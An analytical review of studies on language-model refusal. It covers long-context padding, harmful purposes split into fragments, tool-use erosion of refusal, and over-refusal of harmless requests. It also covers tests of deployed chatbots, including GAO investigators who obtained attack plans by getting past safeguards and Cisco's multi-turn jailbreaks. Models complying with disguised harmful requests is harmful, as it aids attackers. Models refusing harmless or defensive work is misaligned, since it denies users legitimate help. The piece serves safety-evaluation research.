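GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks also depended on the kind of padding. It was highest with fiction, followed by related passages, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. Scores on harmful tasks fell more slowly for GPT-4.1-nano and Grok when the padding came before the task, perhaps because the instructions were then closer to the model's response. But these scores reflect both a model's willingness to do a harmful task and its ability to do it.

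The refusal rates also need some caution. A small share of refusals came after the model had used a tool, so it may already have searched for harmful information. For Grok, this share grew as the prompt got longer. GPT-5's rate isn't directly comparable with the others because Hadeliya and colleagues used a different judge for it, with instructions to count offers of a harmless alternative as refusals. They also reached the models through commercial services and could not tell the models' own refusals from those of any filters.

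### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

Hadeliya and colleagues suspected that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. An experiment with harmless questions shows that this is possible. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models extracts of different lengths from an invented reference work about fictional star systems, guilds and creatures. Some questions contained a false statement, such as the wrong width for a star, and asked whether it was right. The models should have pointed out the error. The table shows how often the models refused to answer.

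| Model | 2,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 70.4% | 89.6% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 12.5% | 36.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 8.8% | 15.4% | Not tested |

The questions differed between lengths, which could have distorted the comparison. Eliav therefore asked the same 20 questions at every length, and refusals still rose.

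Failure to find the facts can't fully explain Claude Haiku's refusals. At 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of direct questions about the reference work correctly, yet Haiku refused 70% of the questions with a false statement. Eliav suggests that models may have learned in training to decline when unsure, because developers penalize confident mistakes. He did not test this, which would require comparing a model before and after that training.

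If a model declines nearly everything in a long prompt, a keyword judge in a study of harmful requests could count those replies as safety refusals, and the model would appear to have become safer. Testing harmless questions at the same length would show whether the model declines those too.

Formatting can also cause refusals of harmless text. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the prompts with forty unspaced digits, but it refused 44% when the same digits had spaces between them. The service labelled these refusals as cybersecurity cases. The spaces made the prompts slightly longer, but they didn't change the task or make it more harmful.

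### Filler on the same subject as the request

Real long prompts usually contain documents related to the user's question. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, tested this with 1,543 instructions, each paired with web text on the same sensitive subject. The texts averaged 5,424 words. The researchers measured the share of safe responses, which is broader than a refusal rate because it also covers matters such as biased opinions. All 16 models scored lower with the text than without it. The drop ranged from 12 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 61 for Llama-3.1-8B.

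Part of this drop comes from the scoring. With a text, each model responded twice, once with the instruction before the text and once with it after, and passed only if both responses were safe. Without a text, it needed just one safe response. Claude 3.5 Haiku passed 89.9% of the short tests. If its two responses in the long test were independent and each had that same chance of being safe, both would be safe 80.8% of the time. It actually passed 77.7%, so the scoring rule could account for most of the drop. The same calculation predicts 55% for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 13.4%, so most of its decline must have another cause. A model's two responses are probably similar, which would make the rule's effect smaller than these figures suggest.

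The choice of instructions may also have widened the gap. Annotators wrote three instructions for each text, and the researchers kept the one most likely to cause a safety problem. Nearly a quarter of the final instructions ask for a summary or a rewrite. A model can't summarize or rewrite a harmful document it hasn't received, so some responses in the short test may have been safe only because the text was missing.

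Lu and colleagues ran a better test of whether the text's content matters, pairing 400 of the instructions with random words, a text on another subject or the original text, all of the same length. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two from the Llama 3.1 family) were least safe with the original text. Random words and unrelated texts gave similar results. The kind of text made a clear difference to the GPT models but only a small one to the Llama models.

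They also varied the length for 200 instructions, keeping the most relevant paragraphs in the shorter versions. The GPT models became sharply less safe with the first 500 words and then changed little, which suggests that they reacted to the subject of the text. The two Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew, even though each addition was less relevant than the last. This is some of the better evidence that length itself has an effect, though it comes from a single model family. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, also found that related filler had more effect than unrelated filler.

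If long prompts weaken refusal because safety training contains mostly short ones, training on long safety examples should help. A different paper also called *LongSafety* (2024) introduces a set of such examples and reports that models trained on it became safer in long contexts without losing general ability. Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks and lengths.

Lu and colleagues also suggest protecting models by reducing long inputs to their main points. But shortening an input can weaken refusal, as it did in Nguyen and Lin's tests, which compressed requests into vectors. A summary in ordinary words might not have that effect.

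### Text that builds up during tool use

An agent's prompt grows as its tools return results. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests that each included an image, with and without tools such as zooming and text recognition. The share of requests that a model failed to refuse was higher with tools for every model, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. It rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

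The researchers suggest that tool results bury the original request, because models failed to refuse more often as the number of tool calls rose. But for this analysis they kept only requests that a model had refused without tools, so the failure rate started at zero and could only rise. The models also controlled how many calls they made. A model that is already going to comply will probably make more calls, so the extra calls may be a result of compliance rather than its cause.

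Two further experiments by Takehi and colleagues avoid that problem. In the first, repeating the original request and image just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6% on average, even though it made the prompt longer, so length alone can't be what weakened refusal. The distance between the request and the answer is a better explanation, although the repetition may also have acted as a reminder. The second experiment gave models a fake zoom tool that returned the original image unchanged. They failed to refuse 34.2% of the time, compared with 34.0% for models with a working zoom tool, so the failures did not depend on new information from the tool.

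Tool descriptions may affect refusals more than prompt length does. In *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% when the prompt also contained an agent's role, instructions and tool descriptions. To check whether the extra length caused the drop, the researchers padded the chatbot prompt to a similar length with harmless role descriptions.

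They then measured how well activity along the refusal direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.927 with the short prompt, 0.916 with the padded one and 0.740 with the full agent prompt. Models from Qwen and Mistral showed the same pattern. Rewriting the structured tool descriptions as plain text recovered most of the loss. This control is strong evidence that the format weakened the signal more than length did. However, Pan and colleagues used it only to study internal activity, not refusal rates, and the padding was only as long as the agent prompt.

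Long conversations also change the prompt's length and content together. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe responses fell from nearly 100% to about 45% over roughly the first eleven turns with a persistently hostile user. By then, the prompt was longer but also contained earlier harmful requests and the model's own partial concessions, so the paper does not present accumulated context as the only cause.

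### Separating length from other causes

Each alternative explanation calls for its own control, and the studies differ in which ones they have.

| What the control tests | Control | Studies that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Same requests and same kind of filler at several lengths | Kim and colleagues, Hadeliya and colleagues |
| Content | Several kinds of filler at the same length | Kim and colleagues, Hadeliya and colleagues, Lu and colleagues |
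| Position | Same filler before and after the request | Hadeliya and colleagues; Lu and colleagues test both orders but combine them in one score |
| Lost ability | Harmless tasks or questions at the same length | Hadeliya and colleagues, Eliav |
| Selection | No filtering of requests by whether models refuse them in short prompts | Hadeliya and colleagues |

*LongGuard* (2026) also varies length, position and type of filler separately, but it tests the filters around a model, not the model's own refusals. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* keeps each harmful objective the same across three lengths, though most of its prompts also hide the objective by splitting it into fragments.

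Hadeliya and colleagues have the most complete set of controls, but their published scores on harmless tasks cover only random padding placed after the task. Their comparisons of other padding and positions therefore can't separate lost ability from a change in willingness. None of the padding experiments used examples of refusals as filler, which would test whether models learn from the examples in a prompt.

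Cost is one obstacle to a fuller experiment. Hadeliya and colleagues had to limit the number of models and stopped testing GPT-5 on harmless tasks at 10,000 tokens of padding. A design with harmful and harmless requests, three kinds of filler, two positions and three lengths has 36 conditions. With 100 requests in each and an average prompt of 70,000 tokens, testing one model once would take about 250 million input tokens.

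## Experiments in which the harmful purpose must be inferred

A long document can imply a harmful purpose that no single passage states, whereas padding leaves the request in plain words. A model that helps with such a purpose has made a mistake, because a careful reader could have inferred it. When the text leaves the purpose unclear, the right response depends on facts about the user that the model can't check.

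### The fragment experiment

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, by Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, tests whether models refuse harmful purposes they must infer. It uses the first 100 AdvBench requests, each in four versions. The control contains the request word for word. In the other three versions, several fragments together imply the purpose, but none states it in full. One version has two fragments that complement each other, another has three that depend on each other in order, and the last has four with a missing link that the model must supply. All the prompts end with the same neutral question, so any difference between versions must come from the text before it.

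Fu and colleagues tested every version with no added text and inside roughly 16,000 and 64,000 tokens of unrelated text from books. This gave 1,200 prompts, which they sent to 15 models from 2024 and 2025. A judge model compared each response with the original request and scored it from 1 to 5, where 5 means that the response fully carries out the harmful request. The study's main measure is the safety ratio, the share of the $N$ responses $r_i$ that score below 5:

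$$\mathrm{SR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{score}(r_i)<5\big]$$

Another model checked the 300 sets of fragments. No single fragment stated a whole request, but in 295 sets the fragments together implied the request. In 54% of the sets, at least one fragment hinted at harm, so the purpose was not always well hidden.

### Separating inference from length

The table shows safety ratios averaged over the 15 models and, for inferred purposes, over the three fragment versions.

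| Added text | Purpose stated | Purpose inferred | Gap in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 55.6% | 44.4 (40.4 to 48.4) |
| 16,000 tokens | 95.9% | 43.2% | 52.6 (49.2 to 56.0) |
| 64,000 tokens | 94.5% | 41.9% | 52.6 (49.2 to 56.1) |

With no added text, the safety ratio is almost 100% when the request states its harmful purpose and about 55% when the model must infer it. Adding 64,000 tokens lowers the ratio for inferred purposes by another 14 points, 12 of them within the first 16,000 tokens. Long text also lowers the ratio for stated purposes by about 5 points, so only about 8 of the 14 points are specific to inferred purposes.

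Most of the effect of inference appears with just two fragments. Without added text, the average ratio was 60% with two fragments, 54% with three and 52% with four. The three versions differ in more than the amount of reasoning they require, so this small decline doesn't measure the effect of harder reasoning.

The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. The figures below come from the paper's results for each model, and those for inferred purposes are again averages over the three fragment versions.

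| Model | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no added text | Inferred, 16,000 | Inferred, 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 100% | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 98% | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 33% | 27% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 8% | 19% | 22% |
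| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 27% | 5% | 6% |

Length mattered far more than inference for GPT-OSS 120B, which had the highest ratio of all 15 models with no added text but fell slightly below the average at 64,000 tokens. Inference was the main problem for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which fully complied with more than nine in ten inferred requests even in short prompts. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that often complied with stated requests in long text, so length weakened its safeguards even when it had nothing to infer.

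Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Next scored better on safety in long contexts than in short ones. A failed answer counts as safe, so the models may have become either more cautious or worse at putting the fragments together. Fu and colleagues tested comprehension on three other models, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

The distance between fragments can matter as well as the length of the text. In a separate test with 16,000 tokens, GPT-OSS 120B had a safety ratio of 79% when the fragments were next to each other and 58% when they were far apart. For the smaller GPT-OSS 20B, the difference was only about 3 points. At least in some models, then, part of the apparent effect of length may be due to the distance between fragments.

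AdvBench contains many near-duplicates, so the confidence intervals based on its first 100 requests are too narrow. They also account only for the choice of requests, not the choice of models. But the gap also appears with other requests. When Fu and colleagues ran three of the models on all 520 AdvBench requests, the average ratio for inferred purposes fell from 80.6% with no added text to 47.3% at 64,000 tokens, while the ratio for stated purposes stayed above 97%. Length affected these three models more than it affected the 15 models on average. On 100 HarmBench requests at 64,000 tokens, two models had ratios of 91% and 92% for stated purposes and between 51% and 71% for inferred ones.

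### Partial help and failed answers count as safe

Despite the paper's title, the safety ratio includes more than refusals. Under its instructions, the judge gives a 1 if the model declines or changes the subject, a 2 for warnings and general remarks, and a 4 for clearly prohibited content that doesn't directly fulfil the request. All of these count as safe, as does a response from a model that failed to find the fragments. The true rate of harmful help could therefore be higher than the ratios imply, and the refusal rate is probably lower than the safety ratio.

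One advantage of the strict threshold is that it avoids the cases on which judges disagree most. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* compared two judges and found that their over-refusal rates correlated almost perfectly ($r=0.990$), while their rates of harmful compliance correlated only weakly ($r=0.356$). The judges disagreed mostly about indirect help and answers with disclaimers. In the fragment experiment, three judge models gave identical scores to 96% or 97% of the responses they compared. But Fu and colleagues had no human labels, and models can make the same mistakes.

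### Whether the models understood the fragments

To test comprehension, Fu and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart to each request and split it into fragments in the same way. GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 3 Flash each correctly reconstructed 95% to 100% of the harmless purposes from fragments at every context length. The weakest result came from GPT-OSS 20B at 64,000 tokens, where it correctly handled only 75% of the harmless requests stated in full.

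Fu and colleagues conclude that difficulty in reconstructing the purpose can't explain the safety gap. Their scoring already supports this, because a model that can't combine the fragments is unlikely to score 5, so poor comprehension would raise the safety ratio. The control is more useful for interpreting the responses that counted as safe. With four fragments and 64,000 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B reconstructed every harmless purpose and had a safety ratio of 40% on the harmful ones. If it understood both kinds equally well, few of the safe responses were due to confusion.

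That assumption is uncertain because a model can restate fragments in a sensible order without considering how someone would use the result. Success on the harmless version therefore doesn't prove that the model recognized the harmful purpose. The test may also have been small. Every accuracy Fu and colleagues report for it is a multiple of 5%, which would fit about 20 items per setting. A perfect score on 20 items is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 83%.

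A larger problem is that the fragments not only make the purpose less visible but also supply parts of the answer, which the model only has to assemble. The control prompt contains only the harmful request, so the model would have to answer from its own knowledge. The supplied information makes a score of 5 easier to reach, and a model may treat the task as summarizing a document. Some of the 44-point gap may therefore come from this information rather than from the need to infer a purpose.

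A better control would state the request openly and supply the same information. If models refused that version nearly every time, the hidden purpose would be the likely cause of the gap. The supplied information also affects how much harm a response does. A model that puts together fragments the user already has helps the user less than one that provides missing knowledge, but the judge gives both responses the same score.

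### More reasoning before the answer

Some models let users set how much the model reasons before answering. Fu and colleagues varied this setting for GPT-OSS 120B and measured the model's safety ratio on requests whose harmful purpose must be inferred.

| Added text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

Raising effort from low to high added 20 points in short prompts and 51 in long ones. At 64,000 tokens, with the other models at their usual settings, the same model would rank second from last of the 15 at low effort and third at high effort. A published result for a reasoning model therefore means little without its effort setting.

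GPT-OSS 20B's written reasoning gives some indication of why more effort helps. At 16,000 tokens and low effort, 73% of its responses were unsafe and had reasoning that never identified the purpose as harmful. At high effort, this share fell to 13%. The share in which the model noticed the harm but complied anyway, adding a warning, fell less, from 20% to 10%. These figures fit the idea that extra reasoning helps a model recognize harm, but they are only correlations. High effort also made the reasoning more than twelve times as long, which makes each answer slower and more expensive.

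Multi-turn attacks have also succeeded less often against a reasoning model than against its non-reasoning version. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) measured attack success rates from 42% to 100% across ten models, with 97% for Kimi K2 and 42% for its reasoning version. The study's two judges agreed only moderately. Multi-turn methods are also hard to compare because a higher success rate may simply mean that a method was allowed more attempts (*MT-JailBench*, 2026).

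### The cost in refused harmless requests

A simple instruction can make models much safer when they must infer a harmful purpose. Fu and colleagues added a system prompt that asked models to consider the potential harm of the combined information. The average safety ratio rose from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1, from 68% to 97% for GPT-OSS 20B and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. The models could evidently recognize many of the harmful purposes when told to look for them.

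To test whether the instruction also increased over-refusal, Fu and colleagues sent the same three models 100 harmless but sensitive requests at each length. With the instruction, GPT-5.2 refused 13.3% of them, up from 2.3%, and GPT-OSS 20B refused 11.7%, up from 4.7%. GPT-4.1 refused slightly fewer with the instruction than without it, so a large gain in safety doesn't always bring more over-refusal. These rates count only complete refusals, so they wouldn't show whether a model's answers became vaguer.

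Additional safety training led to more over-refusal. Fu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with two versions that other researchers had trained for safety, measuring how often each refused the harmless requests in XSTest.

| Version | Safety ratio, purpose stated | Safety ratio, purpose inferred | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
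| SafePath | 100.0% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 100.0% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

STAR-1 reached a perfect score on requests that stated their harmful purpose, but it fully complied with 45% of those whose purpose had to be inferred and refused more than a third of the harmless requests. It may have learned largely to react to alarming words, which would produce all three results.

The over-refusal rates of 41.2% and 36.4% are very high for XSTest. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), recent models wrote refusals to only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest requests. The same models refused 15.2% to 45.2% of FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests, so a model with a low rate on XSTest can still over-refuse. Over-refusal can also come from a filter rather than the model's training. On a difficult part of OR-Bench, a filter blocked 17.4% of the harmless requests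 sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%.

How much safety training increases over-refusal also depends on the model and the method. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied STAR-1 training to three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. These refused 12.8% to 19.2% of XSTest, compared with the 36.4% that Fu and colleagues found for the older model. The paper also introduced a method that teaches a model to look up safety rules only when it needs them. Across five safety benchmarks, models trained this way gave safe responses about 99% of the time, compared with 90% to 93% after STAR-1 training. Their average over-refusal was 4% to 6%, compared with 19% to 22% after STAR-1 training.

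This comparison probably favors the new method. The classifier that judged the final results also supplied the rewards during training, so the models had been trained to score well on it. Some of the harmless training requests came from OR-Bench, as did the over-refusal test with the largest improvement. Still, over-refusal was low on the other four tests too, so making a model safe doesn't have to make it refuse many harmless requests. Wang and colleagues did not test requests whose purpose a model has to infer from fragments.

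### Requests whose purpose is open

In the fragment experiment, every harmful prompt has a known harmful purpose. The text of many real requests doesn't make the purpose clear, and people rely on the circumstances to decide whether an answer is acceptable. Researchers can study this by keeping the request fixed and changing the stated context.

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 450 harmful-looking SORRY-Bench requests with a safe context and an unsafe one. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations, and the context had a large and statistically significant effect on their judgments. A benchmark that labels each request without its context will therefore count some reasonable answers as failures and some needless refusals as successes.

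Seven models also judged the same combinations. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, their agreement with the human majority ranged from 77.8% for GPT-4o to 89.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version of Dolphin, a model trained to answer harmful requests, reached 80.3%, so the ability to judge a context is evidently distinct from willingness to refuse. Sun and colleagues found that commercial models disagreed with people particularly in safe contexts, which suggests the models were too cautious. However, these models are now old, and judging whether an answer would be safe is a different task from deciding whether to give one.

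Stating a legitimate purpose can also increase refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a supervised competition. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. When a request mentioned the user's authorization or defensive role, the models refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% otherwise. When the request also contained terms associated with attacks, such as "exploit", the refusal rate was 50%.

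Students may have been more likely to mention their authorization when the task was sensitive, which could explain part of the difference. Campbell and colleagues therefore resent the refused requests without these statements, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but they resent only refused requests, so the rate could fall by chance but could not rise. They would also have needed to resend those requests unchanged to measure how much of the fall was due to chance. Their overall figures imply that only about 140 requests mentioned authorization. Their pattern matching also counted vague guidance as refusal, so the rates include answers that gave some help.

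If the effect is real, a plausible cause is that models have learned to treat a claim of authorization as a warning sign, since they can't verify it and people trying to get around safeguards often make the same claim. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) similarly reports that stating a legal authority made small models refuse more harmless requests.

Operators can also state a context in the system prompt. Weidener and colleagues tested four alternative system prompts on 36 of their biology prompts. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three models varied by between 26.7 and 86.7 points. The Anthropic models' rates may have been stable because of a filter that ignores the stated context. Such a filter would also refuse researchers with good reasons to ask, so the stability doesn't necessarily show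 better judgment.

The wording of a request can matter as well as its stated purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in harmless, dual-use and malicious versions, with four paraphrases of each dual-use version. On average, models responded safely to all five wordings of a dual-use request in 53% of cases, to none in 21%, and to only some in 25%. Some of this variation may be random, because many of the models ran at their default temperature and could have responded differently to the same wording. Sending one wording five times would show how much of the 25% is due to chance.

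### Partial answers instead of refusal

When a request's purpose is unclear, refusing fails to help honest users, and answering in full may help malicious ones. OpenAI's safe-completion training aims for partial answers instead. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes a training reward that falls in proportion to the severity of any unsafe content and rises when the answer helps the user, either directly or indirectly, such as by offering a safer alternative. OpenAI reports that models trained this way were safer on dual-use requests, made mistakes that were less severe, and were more helpful than models trained to refuse.

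In principle, this approach should also help when the purpose must be inferred, because a model that checks its own answer for harmful content doesn't need to find it in the request. The evidence so far is mixed. With no added text, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, successors to the first product that OpenAI trained this way, fully complied with 28% and 15% of the requests whose purpose had to be inferred, compared with 76% for the older GPT-4.1. That is a large improvement, but the models differ in many other ways, and a model that checked its output reliably would have complied with almost none of these requests.

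A partial answer is safe only if it leaves out the harmful details. Uppaal and colleagues sorted responses to dual-use requests by type and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade their safety. The models they tested almost never refused outright.

| Type of response | Share of responses | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General answer on the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
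| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

General answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones. Uppaal and colleagues explain that an answer without step-by-step instructions can still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. Changing the task to a safer one was much more successful, although the models may have done this mainly when a safer version was easy to find. To show that the type of answer causes the difference, researchers would need to compare all three types of answer from the same model to the same request.

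Safe answers to dual-use requests can be almost as useful as answers to harmless ones. Uppaal and colleagues rated helpfulness from 0 to 1 and scored unsafe responses as 0. When a model responded safely to both the harmless and the dual-use version of a task, the dual-use answer scored only 0.04 lower on average. This comparison excludes the tasks on which models gave unsafe answers, where safety and usefulness may conflict most.

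Partial answers are also harder to grade than refusals. On dual-use prompts, the automatic grader's harm scores differed from the human average by 0.78 points on a scale of 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 for a single human annotator. A refusal rate avoids this difficulty but omits how models answer when they don't refuse. For example, Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 models often added warnings to dual-use answers but still helped.

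A model can recognize that a request needs a limited answer and still not give one. Uppaal and colleagues took the dual-use prompts that had led to unsafe responses and asked each model what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models mostly chose an unrestricted answer, which means they had failed to see the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had included unsafe details when answering the same prompts.

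## Tests of deployed chatbots

In most of the experiments so far, researchers sent requests directly to a model and chose the settings themselves. In consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude, the company chooses the settings and adds protections around the model. For the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), researchers at McGill University ran hostile multi-turn conversations with the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI to test them for the harms listed in a proposed Canadian law. Such tests measure how exposed users are to harmful responses, but they seldom show whether wording, disguised text or length caused a failure.

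### What a product adds to a model

Filters can block a request before the model reads it or remove a response afterwards. Suppose the model gives harmful help in a share $m$ of attempts, and the filter misses a share $f$ of those responses. The user then receives harmful help at the rate

$$\text{exposure}=m\,f$$

If $m$ is 20% and $f$ is 5%, the exposure is 1%. A product with no filter and a model that helps 1% of the time has the same exposure. An outside tester can't tell these two products apart, but if their makers sold the models without filters, the first product's rate would rise to 20% while the second's would stay at 1%.

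Account monitoring matters most for users who keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and leads to a suspension with probability $s$, and the user otherwise tries again. The chance of succeeding before a suspension is

$$\frac{p}{p+s}$$

If $p$ is 1% and accounts are never suspended, a user who keeps trying will almost certainly succeed eventually. If $s$ is 4%, the chance falls to 20%. Someone with five accounts would have a 67% chance, so the protection from suspensions depends partly on how hard it is to open a new account. Laboratory tests that allow hundreds of attempts without suspending anyone may overstate what one account holder can get.

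A deployed chatbot has a system prompt that users don't normally see, and its maker can change this prompt, the filters or the model without notice. If the chatbot refuses a request in May that it answered in April, an outsider can't tell which of these changed, or whether the difference was due to chance.

### The covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) conducts investigations for Congress. For GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), investigators secretly tested the four chatbots with the most users in April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After talking with experts, they chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario.

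All four chatbots produced a plan that GAO judged sufficient to carry out an attack. The two in the bombing scenario each named a target and an exact date and time. The two in the grid scenario named specific substations, and one of them also suggested a season. In every test, the safeguards at some point denied a request, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got past them with common techniques and obtained each plan in less than 12 hours.

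The three reactions probably come from different parts of the products. A model can decline a request itself, but removing text or suspending an account normally takes software outside the model. GAO's published results combine all three reactions into one yes-or-no answer for each platform, so they don't show which part reacted in which test. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators also withheld specific results and model details to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't tell whether rewording, spreading the request over many messages or simple persistence made the difference.

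The best feature of these tests is how the investigators checked the answers. They did research and surveillance and interviewed experts, including, according to ABC News, the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. They are therefore much less likely to have mistaken fluent nonsense for real help than most of the laboratory studies, which rely on a language model that only reads the response. However, the investigators worked out with the experts which parts of the plans they could validate safely, and they did not carry out a whole plan.

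Four successes in four tests is a small sample. If all four chatbots had the same chance of failing such a test, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that chance would be the value $L$ that satisfies

$$L^{4}=0.025$$

which gives about 40%. For any one chatbot, with a single test, the lower end is only 2.5%. The result is good evidence that these safeguards were possible to defeat in spring 2026, but it says almost nothing about how often a given chatbot would fail. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage, notes that GAO itself described the sample as not statistically significant.

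Each of the four tests also involved many requests. An investigator worked for up to 12 hours and could respond to every refusal, so the result is closer to an any-of-K attack success rate (ASR) with an unknown K. Kevin Walsh, who directs technology audits at GAO, said that the safeguards "failed", while the written report describes how the safeguards reacted and the investigators then got around them. These descriptions are compatible, since a study would have recorded some refusals if it scored each response separately but none if it scored only the outcome.

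The tests can't be used to rank the chatbots either. GAO labels its results with letters instead of product names, and a chatbot tested on bombs faced a different task from one tested on the grid. GAO also cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

It is harder to judge how much the chatbots added to the danger. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the chatbots turned it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. To measure the time saved, researchers would have to time people of similar skill doing the same planning without a chatbot.

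The results also apply only to the products as they were in April. According to ABC News, all four companies told GAO they had since improved their models and safeguards. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June. The tests would have to be repeated to show whether the changes worked.

### Accounts registered to children

Deployed chatbots often have information about the user, such as an age given at registration, that laboratory prompts leave out. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN published a test of ten chatbots. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, the testers opened accounts for 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and collected more than 700 responses. Eight of the ten chatbots helped with planning violent attacks. Perplexity and Meta AI did so in nearly every exchange, and Character.AI encouraged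 violence in seven cases.

With around 70 responses per chatbot, this test better shows how often each product helps than GAO's single sessions do. The large differences between products are unlikely to be due to chance. But a chatbot that helps a 13-year-old may be ignoring the user's age, or it may fail to recognize the danger whatever the user's age. Sending the same messages from adult accounts would distinguish between these explanations.

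### Cisco's multi-turn tests

In July 2026, news reports described how researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, had bypassed chatbots' safeguards to obtain information about biological weapons. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal story in which the researchers got this information from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline gives success rates of up to 88%.

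That number matches the highest rate in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report Cisco had published in May. Conley and Chang tested 15 commercial models with 2,006 single prompts each and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The multi-turn success rates ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. Each rate is an average over all the multi-turn attacks on one model, so if the headline's 88% comes from this report, it isn't a success rate for questions about biological weapons.

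Each test is pass or fail. A single-prompt attack succeeds if the model fails the test, and the multi-turn rate is the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal. This scoring does not measure how useful a response would be. The topics also vary greatly in seriousness, and in the single-prompt tests the models were weakest on hate speech, profanity and specialized advice.

| Model | Single-prompt ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
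|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

These increases are too large to be due to chance. Each model faced an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks, drawn from only about 97 conversations. If attacks within a conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the margin of error for a rate of 25% could be nearly 9 percentage points instead of 4. GPT-5.4's rise of 22 points would still be much larger than that.

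It is less clear whether the extra turns caused the increases. Three of Amazon's models had lower rates in the multi-turn tests, including Nova Lite, whose rate fell by almost 35 points. An attacker who can try again and adapt should normally do at least as well as one with a single try, so the two tests probably differ in more than the number of turns. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative, not causal.

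One comparison changed only a single setting. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 44.83 percentage points. This agrees with the laboratory studies in which reasoning made models harder to defeat over several turns. It also matters for products because a company can change such a setting without its customers knowing. The attacker's strategy seems to have mattered less than the choice of model. Within every family of strategies, the success rates for the most and least resistant models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

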